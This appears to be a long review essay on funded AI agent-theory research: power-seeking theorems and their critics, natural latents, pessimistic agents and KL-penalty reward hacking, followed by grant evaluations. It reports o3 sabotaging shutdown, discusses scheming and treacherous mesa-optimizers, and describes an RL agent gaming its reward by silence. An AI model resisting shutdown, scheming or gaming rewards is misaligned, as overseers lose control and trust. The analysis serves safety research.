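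The proof also needs the separation to hold in the other direction, which Krakovna and Kramar don't discuss. Suppose the training room had an off switch that the agent never pressed. If the agent's goal had given a huge reward for being off, pressing the switch would have been its best move, so that goal doesn't fit its behaviour in training. Swapping rewards among unseen states can therefore remove a goal from the set of goals that fit that behaviour. The theorem holds when training and the new situation are separate worlds, like different levels of a game, but people will deploy many real systems in places that resemble their training.

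The most doubtful assumption is that an agent's goal is drawn at random from the reward functions that fit its training, and CoinRun is evidence against it. Most reward functions that fit the training levels give arbitrary rewards in unseen ones, so an agent with a randomly drawn goal would usually head for some arbitrary spot when the coin moved. The real agents instead ran to the end of the level, as they had in training. Training seems to favour simple goals that carry over from familiar situations, and these might include accepting shutdown or resisting it. Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw among their simplifying assumptions and ask others to study how likely it is to hold.

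### Does wanting power mean taking it?

Thorstad has criticised the theorems since 2024, when he raised five challenges in a working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. His central point is that an agent can find something useful for its goals without pursuing it at the expense of everything else it values. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To support Carlsmith's conclusion, the theorems would have to show that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

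The bank example is less damaging to the mathematics than it looks, because the reward function in Turner's model covers everything the agent cares about, including any scruples. If the robot goes right, it has already weighed all its goals. But going right harms nobody in that model, and an agent could seek POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, in order to save whales. They only conjecture that the agent would also take resources from others, and Thorstad is correct that their proofs don't establish this.

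He also questions whether the threat would last, using a trick he calls Dreamland. It replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. With 3 ordinary end states and 97 in Dreamland, a patient agent that can stay in any of them will have its highest reward in Dreamland in 97% of arrangements. By the logic of the theorem, engineers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. A defender might answer that an intelligent agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another. But then the agent might also treat a very large Dreamland much like a single "off" state, and one could no longer predict its behaviour from the number of states.

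The best reply is that two states should count separately only if training could produce an agent that cares about the difference between them. People train systems to care about differences in the outside world and hardly ever about the number of sheep. Counting states this way prevents the trick, but it makes the result depend on facts about training that the 2021 model leaves out.

Thorstad's last objection is to the shuffles themselves. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a villain, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of acts creates many more villainous ways to assign the numbers, but doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, an agent that learned its values from reasonably good training may be far from having the shuffled versions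 of those values.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem partly answers Thorstad's objection, because it only allows swaps between goals that fit the training equally well. Thorstad's upbringing, which plays the role of training here, presumably covered robbery, so the villain's values would not fit it. His objection is therefore stronger for familiar choices than for situations unlike anything in training. Thorstad replies that large language models have trained on text about nearly everything, which leaves fewer such situations. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it proposed sensible strategies and refused to infect people with tumours to speed up the research.

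That is some evidence that the model understands the moral problem, but weak evidence about what it would do with real power. Ngo argues that a misaligned system would behave well as long as it expected people to penalise bad behaviour. Such a system would give the same answer as a well-meaning one.

### What if goals really were random?

Even randomly chosen goals may not lead to catastrophe. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks which choices rationality favours when an agent's desires are chosen at random. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires and keeping options open.

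The bias against chance can be quite small. Suppose an agent must choose outcome A, outcome B or a coin toss between C and D, and values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is the best choice in 7/24 of cases, or about 29%, instead of a third, because its value is the average of two numbers and averages are less often extreme.

The bias towards keeping options open is the closest to Turner's result. But Gallow argues that disempowering people might remove options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with. An agent that prefers to keep its options also need not make them as secure as possible. One could reply to the point about interaction that people who can switch the agent off threaten all its options at once. The agent would then have to weigh that threat against what it gains from having people around, and neither Gallow nor Turner gives a general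 way to do this.

Two other philosophical papers concern the wider argument more than the theorems. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that anyone who says resources promote most goals needs to explain what promoting a goal means. POWER gives one possible answer, the average of the best returns available from a state. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Turner's theorems don't assume this requirement, because the reward function in each case is fixed from the start.

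### Predicting an agent without knowing its goal

The most careful defence so far is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney, also a philosopher, replaces the MDP and its per-step rewards with a finite decision tree that has at least three possible final outcomes. Some branches are the agent's own choices and others depend on chance, so each strategy gives a lottery over the outcomes. The agent always maximises expected utility, and it has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

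Its utility function is random, in the sense that Tarsney assumes only three things about how likely different functions are. Swapping outcomes does not change the probabilities, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. He can then prove two useful results:

- If one option offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones, the agent is more likely to choose it. Ties are settled at random.
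- If one option lets the agent improve on all the other's lotteries in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses it.

The first result covers survival, with some idealisation. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. The second might cover money or computing power, to the extent that they help with any goal. Gallow had warned that power becomes trivially useful if one defines it as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that even elementary results can be informative, because an agent that prefers more power may also accept a risk to get it. For example, suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.6 where it is, 0.9 in a more powerful position, and 0 if it tries for that position and fails. It will try whenever the chance of failure is below one third.

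But many choices can't be settled without more information about the goal. Suppose there are four outcomes, each worth either 1 or 0 to the agent. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each.

| What the agent likes | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
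|---|---|---|
| All outcomes but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney proves that no measure can rank every pair of options by power and also predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof draws on cases where an agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. This limit is serious because real choices nearly always open some possibilities and close others.

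The limit matters less if an agent can get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney argues that this would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it had very serious drawbacks. His results imply much less in a world with many powerful agents, where none has a realistic chance of anything like absolute power. He also leaves open whether AI systems will have anything like random goals or will have a preference against seeking power.

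One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept anyone else's suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the toppings. If they stop deferring and want different toppings, they can no longer all have that power. Turner's online series on the theorems includes work on POWER in games with several players, but nobody has yet proved when an agent that wants power also gains by taking it from others. This is the step that matters most for Carlsmith's argument, and Tarsney leaves it to future research.

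### Turner's change of mind

Turner's doubts about his theorems began with an online debate with Ngo, which he thought he had won. Ngo argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and that studying such policies could mislead people about intelligent systems. He compared an optimal policy in a small example to a cheat sheet that lists the best action for every state, which is different from skill. Turner compared his approach to that of physicists who start with a spherical cow and add the differences that matter. He later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been very right and that not listening had made his own work "way less impactful".

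By 2022 he had a more specific argument, which he called "Reward is not the optimization target". A simple training rule for a network that chooses actions is

change in w = α × R × ∂ log π(a) / ∂w

where w is one of the network's adjustable values, α is the learning rate, R is the reward and π(a) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took. The reward sets how strongly each experience changes the network. Nothing in the rule makes the network want reward.

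For example, a robot might choose between two exits, with a reward of 6 for going left and 10 for going right. It goes right with probability e^w / (1 + e^w), which is 50% when w is 0. From there, with a learning rate of 0.1, a reward of 10 for going right raises the probability of going right to 62%, while a reward of 6 for going left raises the probability of going left to 57%. If the robot happens to go left on its first few tries, each one makes the next more likely, and it may settle into a habit of going left and rarely try the right exit, even though the optimal policy is to go right.

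If Turner's argument is correct, we can learn little about what training will produce by counting the reward functions for which an action is optimal. He has since written that the 2021 paper makes this mistake "super strongly" and the 2022 paper less strongly, and he revised both. He also hesitated to promote the 2022 paper because he thought it would encourage misguided worries about systems that maximise utility.

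He is still proud of the 2021 paper and finds the theory in the 2022 paper beautiful. He thinks the theorems are informative about systems that do choose based on outcomes, such as the number of diamonds a decision leads to, and that the 2022 paper might apply to realistic agents. But he wishes he had stopped this research sooner. He couldn't imagine anyone looking back and saying that alignment would have failed without his work on power-seeking. The researcher who had recommended his paper at DeepMind disagreed, saying that others might build on his definitions to design systems with no incentive to seek power, and that the paper could help convince machine learning researchers that alignment is hard.

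Turner also turned against related arguments. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he argued against a counting argument for scheming, which means behaving well in training only to get the chance to pursue other goals later. The argument is roughly that more possible models scheme than don't, so training will probably produce one that does. By then he thought there was too little evidence that future language models would become an existential risk without somebody directing them towards large-scale tasks. In September 2024 he wrote that he was less gloomy about technical alignment than he had been and worried more about misuse.

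One reply to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* is that Turner attacked a version of the counting argument that its best-known supporters don't hold. Another reply, more relevant to the theorems, concerns systems that search through possible futures for the one with the highest score, then train a network on the results, as the chess and Go program AlphaZero does. During the search, such a system really does optimise for the score. The commenter expects AI to develop in this direction and thinks most of the danger lies there.

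This reply is good but incomplete. If a system plans towards outcomes it values, the theorems can apply to those values, whatever reward its designers used in training. Turner accepts this point. But someone would still have to show which values training gives such systems, and how evenly those values are spread over an orbit.

### Have experiments tested the theorems?

By 2025, researchers could test directly whether a trained model would let someone switch it off. EA Crux Project reports that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, sabotaged its shutdown in 79% of cases when it had no explicit instruction about shutdown, and in 7% when it was told to allow it. The summary also reports 0% for models trained with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, and presents the o3 result as the theory coming true in current systems.

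These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution, but even if accurate, they don't confirm the theorems. The 79% is how often one trained model behaved in a certain way. The theorems are about the share of possible goals under which an agent would avoid shutdown, and repeated trials of a single model don't sample those goals.

The differences between the figures are also evidence against the mathematical explanation. One instruction cut the rate from 79% to 7%, and a competitor's models reportedly didn't resist at all. Task wording and training evidently matter a lot, and the 2021 model includes neither. A defender of the theorems could say that the instruction gave o3 a different goal, much as changing a parameter redirects a retargetable agent. That is possible, but o3 may also have resisted because it was trying to finish its task, or because training had rewarded it for getting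 round obstacles. The 7% rate is worrying whatever the explanation, because an off switch that fails that often isn't a reliable safeguard.

Experiments with simpler agents address Krakovna and Kramar's question more directly, because they show what a trained agent does when several goals fit its training. Thorstad describes one agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where there were many, then destroyed the forest in a new environment. Both had learned something other than what their designers intended. But neither had to choose whether to be shut down, and Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about advanced agents from such simple ones.

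A small direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could build the robot's fork with its four end states, train a separate agent on each of the 24 arrangements of the rewards, and count how many go right. Perfectly patient optimal agents would go right in 18 cases. To test Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, researchers could train many agents on the same task from different random starting values, put them in a new environment with an off switch, and compare the share that avoid it with n/(n + 1). Large language models would be much harder to test this way, because nobody has a list of the states whose rewards could be shuffled.

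## What came of the other agent-theory grants?

Turner's theorems depend on how the modeller divides the world into states, and nobody knows how a trained network divides it. John Wentworth studies a closely related question. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that people and neural networks settle on similar summaries of the world. If it is true, a network that learns to predict the world will probably have something like our concept of a tree, even if nobody defined trees for it.

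Hubinger gave two reasons why this mattered for neural networks when he recommended a grant to Wentworth in the Fund's May 2021 report. First, a better understanding of abstractions should help researchers work out what happens inside a model. Second, the hypothesis bears on how hard alignment is. Wentworth had argued in his post "Alignment By Default" that there was a non-negligible chance that human concepts are natural enough for any trained model to use similar ones, which could make the model aligned without much special effort. Hubinger thought the answer mattered a great deal for safety strategy but did not expect the new research to change his mind much. Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score.

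Even if the hypothesis is true, a model that has our concept of honesty may still lie. The hypothesis is about what a network can represent, but alignment also depends on what the network tries to do.

### A theorem about shared concepts

The main mathematical result came four years later in *Natural Latents*, where Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one agent can be certain that its concepts will translate into another's. They thank the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for paying for the work.

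A *latent variable* is something that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose that cameras film two rooms in a building. The power is either on or off in the whole building, and each room has a lamp that is lit whenever the power is on. Each room may also have somebody in it, independently of the power and of the other room. Write X₁ and X₂ for what the cameras record in the two rooms, and Λ for the state of the power. Λ is a *natural latent* because it meets two conditions:

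- **Mediation.** Once we know Λ, neither room tells us anything more about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either room on its own is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the rooms, and each uses a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

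The "if" part holds because the state of the power can be determined from either room. Bob's variable has to account for everything the rooms have in common, so it must contain that information. For the "only if" part, Bob could use the full recording of either room as his variable, since each satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must therefore be recoverable from either room, which is the redundancy condition. If she tracked both the power and whether somebody was in room 1, her variable would still satisfy mediation, but if Bob tracked only the power, he could not recover whether somebody was in room 1.

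Real concepts rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem has an approximate version. It measures the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If Bob's variable falls short of mediation by ε₁ bits, and each room leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

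This bound can loosen quickly. Suppose the power is on half the time and each lamp independently fails 10% of the time. A lit lamp means the power is on, but if the room is dark, there is still a 1 in 11 chance that it is. Observing one room leaves an average of about 0.24 bits of uncertainty about the power, so the theorem allows up to 0.48 bits, almost half of the original 1 bit. If the lamps fail only 1% of the time, the bound is about 0.08 bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's own example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often. A second batch of 1,000 flips leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side that was, so any variable that explains the connection between the batches leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

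### How far does it apply to neural networks?

The theorem has demanding assumptions. Alice and Bob must agree about the probabilities of what they observe and about how to split it into parts, and each must fully explain the connection between the parts. Many situations have no natural latent, even approximately.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because the function that translates Bob's variable into Alice's can be arbitrarily complicated, and the theorem doesn't help anyone find it. If Bob stores the raw recording of room 1, for example, his variable contains the state of the power, but most people wouldn't say that he has the concept of power.

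Wentworth and Lorell offer two intuitive arguments for the stronger claim that different minds will use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts, so a system that can pass on only a little information should tend to keep it. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, so a system that must work even when it loses some of its inputs should tend to track it. Both arguments are plausible for neural networks, but neither is a theorem about training.

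Their paper contains no experiment on a trained network. It cites others' evidence that networks develop concepts people can recognise, that engineers can often merge separately trained networks, and that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. This is good evidence for the general hypothesis, but it doesn't test the mathematical conditions. A more direct test would be to train several networks to predict room 2 from room 1 through a very narrow channel, and check whether they all learned to send the state of the power and leave out the people.

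### An agent that assumes the worst

The grants to David Reber and James Bernardi were for work on an agent that already existed on paper. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, wanted an agent that would avoid disasters its designers had not thought of and so could not forbid. It has a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe, and a list of world-models, each with a probability. At each step it does the following:

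1. It keeps the most probable world-models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95.
2. For every policy, it calculates the lowest expected discounted reward under any of these models. It prefers the policy for which this worst case is best.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do. If the mentor's value exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is 0, it lets the mentor choose the action.

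Like an infra-Bayesian agent, this agent judges policies by their worst case. However, its world-models are complete, and its guarantees hold only if the true world is among them, so it doesn't solve nonrealizability.

In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter can't limit how long this takes. Their safety guarantee concerns any event E that has never happened before. The probability that the agent never brings about E for the first time by its own choice is at least

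1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability that the agent first gave to the true world-model. The number c compares this with the probability of a "trap" model, which matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

To see how the proof works, suppose the robot in the corridor has never seen anyone open the door to the lift shaft. The trap model for this event has so far predicted everything as well as the truth has, so if β is high enough, it stays among the models the robot considers. Opening the door then has a worst case of 0, and the robot does something else or asks its mentor. The robot doesn't need to be told what a lift shaft is, because the theorem only requires that a program could detect the event within the computing limits set for the world-models.

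The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, β = 0.95 gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. To get a 99% guarantee, β has to be 0.9999999. The mentor could act alone for a while first, so that the agent learns more about the world. If this raises w to 0.5, β can fall to 0.999995. But c depends on the event, and designers who can't describe a disaster can't calculate c for it, so they can't be sure they have made the agent pessimistic enough.

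A sufficiently pessimistic agent also leaves welcome surprises to its mentor, but it can still improve on what the mentor does. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

They acknowledge that the agent could run only with a very simple set of world-models. Reber and later Bernardi were supposed to help Cohen build a demonstration.

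### Hubinger's objection

Hubinger had mixed feelings about the demonstration. He suspected that the guarantees would "break in a fundamental way" in deep learning, because engineers choose the data, the network's design and the loss function (the score that training tries to reduce) rather than writing the agent's decision rule. These choices don't determine what kind of agent training produces. A network might act cautiously throughout training because caution was rewarded, then behave differently elsewhere.

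This objection is strong, and a successful demonstration with a hand-written agent would not have answered it. Hubinger still saw some value in the theory because he thought it gave people a better idea of which agent designs were possible, and that they might eventually learn to train one. Bergal and colleagues reported that his opinion was mostly the same when Bernardi took over from Reber, though he thought Bernardi's engineering experience gave the project a reasonable chance of succeeding.

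The problem he raised belongs to *inner alignment*, which concerns whether a trained system pursues the goal its designers trained it for. Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), a plan for a longer document, proposed to define the problem mathematically. According to the prospectus, most earlier work on it was informal or semi-formal, and this had led to misconceptions. Wentworth, Kosoy, Cohen, Shimi, Ngo and Hubinger all commented on the post, which suggests that few people were discussing these questions.

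Cohen had a partial answer by then. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that imitates a demonstrator and asks for help when its plausible models of the demonstrator differ. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose three models put the probability of going left at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, and of going right at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The imitator goes left with probability 0.1, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.6.

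*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the paper, applies this to mesa-optimizers, which are learned models that pursue goals of their own. Suppose one of the plausible models imitates the demonstrator perfectly until it has a chance to do harm. If the true model is also on the list and gives the harmful action a probability of 0, the imitator never takes that action. The treacherous model can only make it ask for help. Requests for help become rare. The sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite, so the probability of a request can exceed 10% only a finite number of times.

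This answers Hubinger's objection for a learner that keeps an explicit list of models and compares them. Ordinary training produces a single network, not a list of models, so the objection still applies there. Even according to the post, mesa-optimizers may be hard to eliminate in practice.

### A test on a language model

Cohen's later work came much closer to what AI companies do. Companies first train a language model to predict text, much of it written by people. They then train it further with rewards, and penalise it for moving too far from the original model, called the base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

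KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities that the new model and the base model give to action a. Suppose the base model would stay silent throughout a conversation once in 22,000 times. A new model that always stays silent has a penalty of ln(22,000), or about 10. A limit of 10 therefore lets the new model do every time what the base model would hardly ever do.

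Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that the penalty is unreliable because the base model only approximates the people it imitates. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't rule out simple behaviour that a person would never choose, so it gives that behaviour some probability. Training with rewards can then select for it. They prove that after a new kind of event, some policy gets nearly the highest possible reward with a penalty no larger than roughly the combined length of three short programs, plus a constant. One program defines the reward, one recognises the event, and one calculates a number that depends on the base model's predictions and the target reward. More training data helps only by making simple new events harder to find, and it does so extremely slowly.

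They cite Turner's 2021 result that optimal policies tend to seek power as one reason to prevent near-maximal reward. They apply the result with their own assumptions, and the experiment doesn't test it.

They used Mixtral, an openly available language model, as both the base model and a simulated student. They trained an agent to play the teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a total KL limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student gave empty replies. Most of the KL penalty came early, when the teacher switched to silence, and staying silent added very little to it.

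| Comparison | Share of conversations in which the base model's teacher was judged better |
|---|---|
| Base model against the agent with a limit of 20 | 88.7% |
| Base model against the agent with a limit of 10 | 84.7% |

The judge was another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Making conversations longer under the same total limit didn't weaken the effect. Empty replies stayed about as common at a limit of 10 and became more common at 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise people who train models to watch the total penalty over a conversation instead of the average per token (a short piece of text).

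The experiment was small, with three agents trained at each limit, not counting a fourth at the lower limit that the team dropped because it had learned too little. The teacher's silence was simple, but not for the reason the proof gives, which is that silence is optimal. The team says this step remains unverified. The other steps seem to hold in a real network, which can't be said of most of the theory the fund paid for.

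To fix this, they proposed replacing the base model with the imitator that asks for help. In theory, a KL limit relative to that imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the trusted person. But in 2024 they didn't know a practical way to approximate the imitator, and said that no leading language model had been trained this way. One option was to compare several networks, but they were reluctant to endorse it where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the networks might all miss the same possibility. Hubinger's objection was therefore still unanswered. Agent theory had helped explain a failure in a trained network, but had not yet produced a trained network with Cohen and Hutter's guarantee.

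### Goal-directedness and the smaller grants

Adam Shimi, who had a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing, wanted to define *goal-directedness*, the property that makes it useful to describe a system as pursuing a goal. Such a definition would fill a gap in Turner's results, which don't distinguish a robot that picks its end state at random from one that looks for the highest reward. A good measure would give the first robot a low score and the second a high one, and would also apply to a network whose code doesn't mention goals.

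Shimi's main publication before the grant was a literature review that sorted the different intuitions behind the idea. Gleave thought it an excellent introduction. He valued work that makes existing research easier to understand, and thought that universities and large AI laboratories gave people too little reason to do it. His main concern was that Shimi's earlier research on distributed computing seemed to have had little influence, with only six citations. Shimi's record in AI safety was still too short to show whether that field suited him better. Hubinger was mentoring Shimi for about an hour a week, which reassured Gleave, and the fund kept Hubinger out of the vote. Later that year, Bergal and colleagues reported that Hubinger was still excited by Shimi's research and had supported giving him extra money to make him more productive.

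It is easier to credit Shimi with the review than with any measure of goal-directedness, but the review was finished before the fund paid him. Most of its readers already worried about goal-directed AI. To reach people who train networks, somebody would have to turn one of the review's intuitions into a number those people could calculate for a network.

Many of the smaller grants paid for learning, so it would be wrong to expect published theorems from them. Habryka knew little about Aysajan Eziz but thought it was a good bet to have more people working with Wentworth. Hubinger had hoped Reber would learn enough from his small project to do more safety research. By late 2021 Reber was doing a doctorate in AI at Columbia University. The fund decided not to pay for a full release from teaching, partly because it was unsure about Reber's own research at that stage.

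### How the results reached people who train models

Cohen's results had the most direct route to practical use. He and his co-authors examined a penalty that companies already used, tested it on a model that other researchers could download, and published their code. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, were among the co-authors. An engineer can follow the advice about the total penalty without accepting the theory behind it, although that doesn't show how many have.

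Wentworth has mostly worked in the other direction, from empirical findings to theory. Researchers found similar representations in different neural networks, and he and Lorell used those findings to motivate their theory. Their theorem could become useful to interpretability researchers, because they could measure its conditions, mediation and redundancy, inside a network. Another researcher would have to take a similar step from theory to measurement before engineers could use Shimi's review.

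The fund can claim more credit for Wentworth's theorem than for Cohen's experiment. Wentworth and Lorell thank the fund by name. Cohen's experiment came closest to current practice, but it has the weakest visible link to the fund's money. Cohen designed the pessimistic agent with support from the Future of Humanity Institute and the Australian Research Council, before the fund paid anyone to work on it, and neither Reber nor Bernardi is an author of the 2024 paper. Reber's and Bernardi's grants may still have helped Cohen develop his ideas.

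## How were the grants judged afterwards?

The fund's managers were pleased with both Turner and Kosoy but published little to support their opinion. In the April 2023 report by Asya Bergal and colleagues, Oliver Habryka wrote that the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years, although he had never been excited about the work on power-seeking. Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, published in August 2023, listed seven grantees who stood out among the fund's "great" grants, including Kosoy but not Turner. Bergal gave no reasons for her choices.

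### What was Habryka praising?

Habryka had expected Turner's general approach to be fruitless, but Turner found more of interest in it than Habryka expected. Habryka also valued Turner's contributions to online and private discussions. He said he had no room to explain how the research had changed his mind, so readers can't tell which results impressed him.

He briefly compared the theorems with the newer work on steering vectors. He called steering vectors an obvious thing to try that might help, and wanted the field to do as much of this work as it could use. He described the theorems as "worth having done", which is weak praise for some of the fund's best grants. His verdict therefore seems to rest mostly on Turner, and to a lesser extent on steering vectors.

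It was also partly a prediction. Habryka was discussing five grants worth $426,911, and more than half of that was $220,000 for a year of research that the fund had not yet paid for. He was explaining why he had recommended that grant, which made a neutral review of the earlier ones less likely. *Alexander Turner*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's undated summary of the same grant, credits Turner with an excellent record, citing power-seeking and steering, and with mentoring promising researchers. The same grantmaking team was behind both funds, so the summary is not independent of Habryka's view.

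The managers could be blunt about failures. In *Review of past grants*, a discussion on the EA Forum, the manager who evaluated a $100,000 grant for a video game about AI safety called it bad in retrospect, because the developer seemed to have done very little with the money. This makes the praise for Turner a little more credible. But a failed theory is harder to recognize than an unreleased game, because its author can keep publishing papers about it for years.

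Managers could also disagree about a grant whose results were easy to see. Bergal's list included a $200,000 grant to Manifold Markets, a prediction market website. Linch Zhang, who had recommended the grant, kept dated notes on it, which Bergal and colleagues published. In March 2022 he mainly wanted to bring three good engineers into the field and keep them together as a team. By June 2023 he was broadly glad the site existed but more confused about the grant's total value, partly because money had become scarcer. Similar notes on Turner and Kosoy would have made it much easier to judge how well the managers' opinions held up.

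### The cost of looking academic

Habryka deeply regretted the "overly academic/formal presentation" of the power-seeking theorems, because it had repeatedly led people to think the results were stronger than they were. He thought Turner regretted it too. He had often seen the same problem in academic work done partly to make a field look legitimate.

The regret is reasonable, since some summaries presented a result about symmetrical model worlds as a claim about AI in general. But the formal presentation also helped the paper circulate at DeepMind. Turner could probably have kept most of this benefit and avoided some of the misunderstanding by stating the symmetry condition wherever he stated the conclusion.

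The fund later also paid for an academic version of steering research, although Thiergart and MacDiarmid had already posted the main findings on LessWrong. According to Zhang and colleagues, the managers hoped that academic criticism would make alignment research more rigorous and that the paper would interest mainstream machine learning researchers. Overstatement is less of a danger in steering research than in work based on theorems, because a sceptical reader can repeat an experiment on a network but has to notice which of a theorem's assumptions fail in the real world.

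### Outside reviews

The only outside review that examined individual grants covered one of the seven to Kosoy, Turner and Malyasova. That review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), looked at the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Turner received his first $30,000 in the April 2019 round, which awarded $875,150 to 21 grantees (EA Funds, *April 2019*, 2019). Kosoy's first grant came more than a year later.

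Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and compared what he found with what he would have expected from the grant. He kept the searches short, aiming to get most of the value of a full evaluation in much less time.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
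| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a conflict of interest. He published his assessments of two grantees as examples and kept the rest private, since a public failure might hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk. Some of the fund's managers saw the full version and told him it was at least somewhat useful. Turner was not one of the two examples, so his grant could be in any row of the table or among the five Sempere left out. The same is true of the three deconfusion grants from April 2019.

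Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40% and found it intuitively disappointing, though he thought it might be right for a fund that looks for occasional large successes. The rate depends heavily on the six grantees he found little about. Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, but excluding those six raises the share to 65%. When he followed up on some grantees with little online presence, he learned that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A quick search could also easily miss a mathematician's unpublished proofs.

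Exceeding low expectations is a weak form of success, because a grant can do so and still be worth less than it cost. This applies to Habryka's praise too, since he had expected very little from Turner's approach.

Two years later, Giving What We Can, which recommends charities to donors, evaluated the fund as a whole, spending an average of about ten researcher-days on each organisation it assessed that year, much of it on planning and correspondence. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, it recommended the fund because it had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money. Giving What We Can knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks, but it wanted the fund to record more of its reasoning and to record it better. The published findings don't mention Kosoy or Turner, so they are evidence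 about how the fund chose grants, not about whether these grants worked.

*GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed reassessing the fund among Giving What We Can's next priorities, but the fund seems to have closed before that happened. The organisation will not apply its 2023 verdict to the successor fund, which has a new team and a different scope.

### Why there was so little follow-up

Grantees sent the fund progress reports every six months, according to the discussion in *Review of past grants*, and managers used them when the same people reapplied. A participant who had examined EA Funds in 2022 found that it had made hundreds of grants but had never published an assessment of their results. Another participant, apparently one of the fund's managers, was sad about this and said that better public retrospectives would be a top priority if there were more time.

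The fund had very little staff time for follow-up. Habryka estimated in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that it made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. At 1,800 working hours a year per full-time position, that is 2,700 hours, or about three hours for each of the 878 applications received in the year to March 2023, if no time went to follow-up.

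Paying for outside evaluation could have solved part of the problem. One participant in the EA Forum discussion suggested spending 2% of the fund's grant money on it. For the seven grants to Kosoy, Turner and Malyasova, that would be about $6,500, enough to pay a mathematician at Kosoy's rate for a little over three weeks. In that time, the evaluator could read the main papers and interview ten researchers who had cited them about what they would have done differently without those papers. Three weeks would be too short to settle whether infra-Bayesianism will ever make an AI system safer. Habryka expected Kosoy's work to expose mistaken assumptions, so the evaluator could also ask which assumptions the researchers had given up.

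### Would the work have happened anyway?

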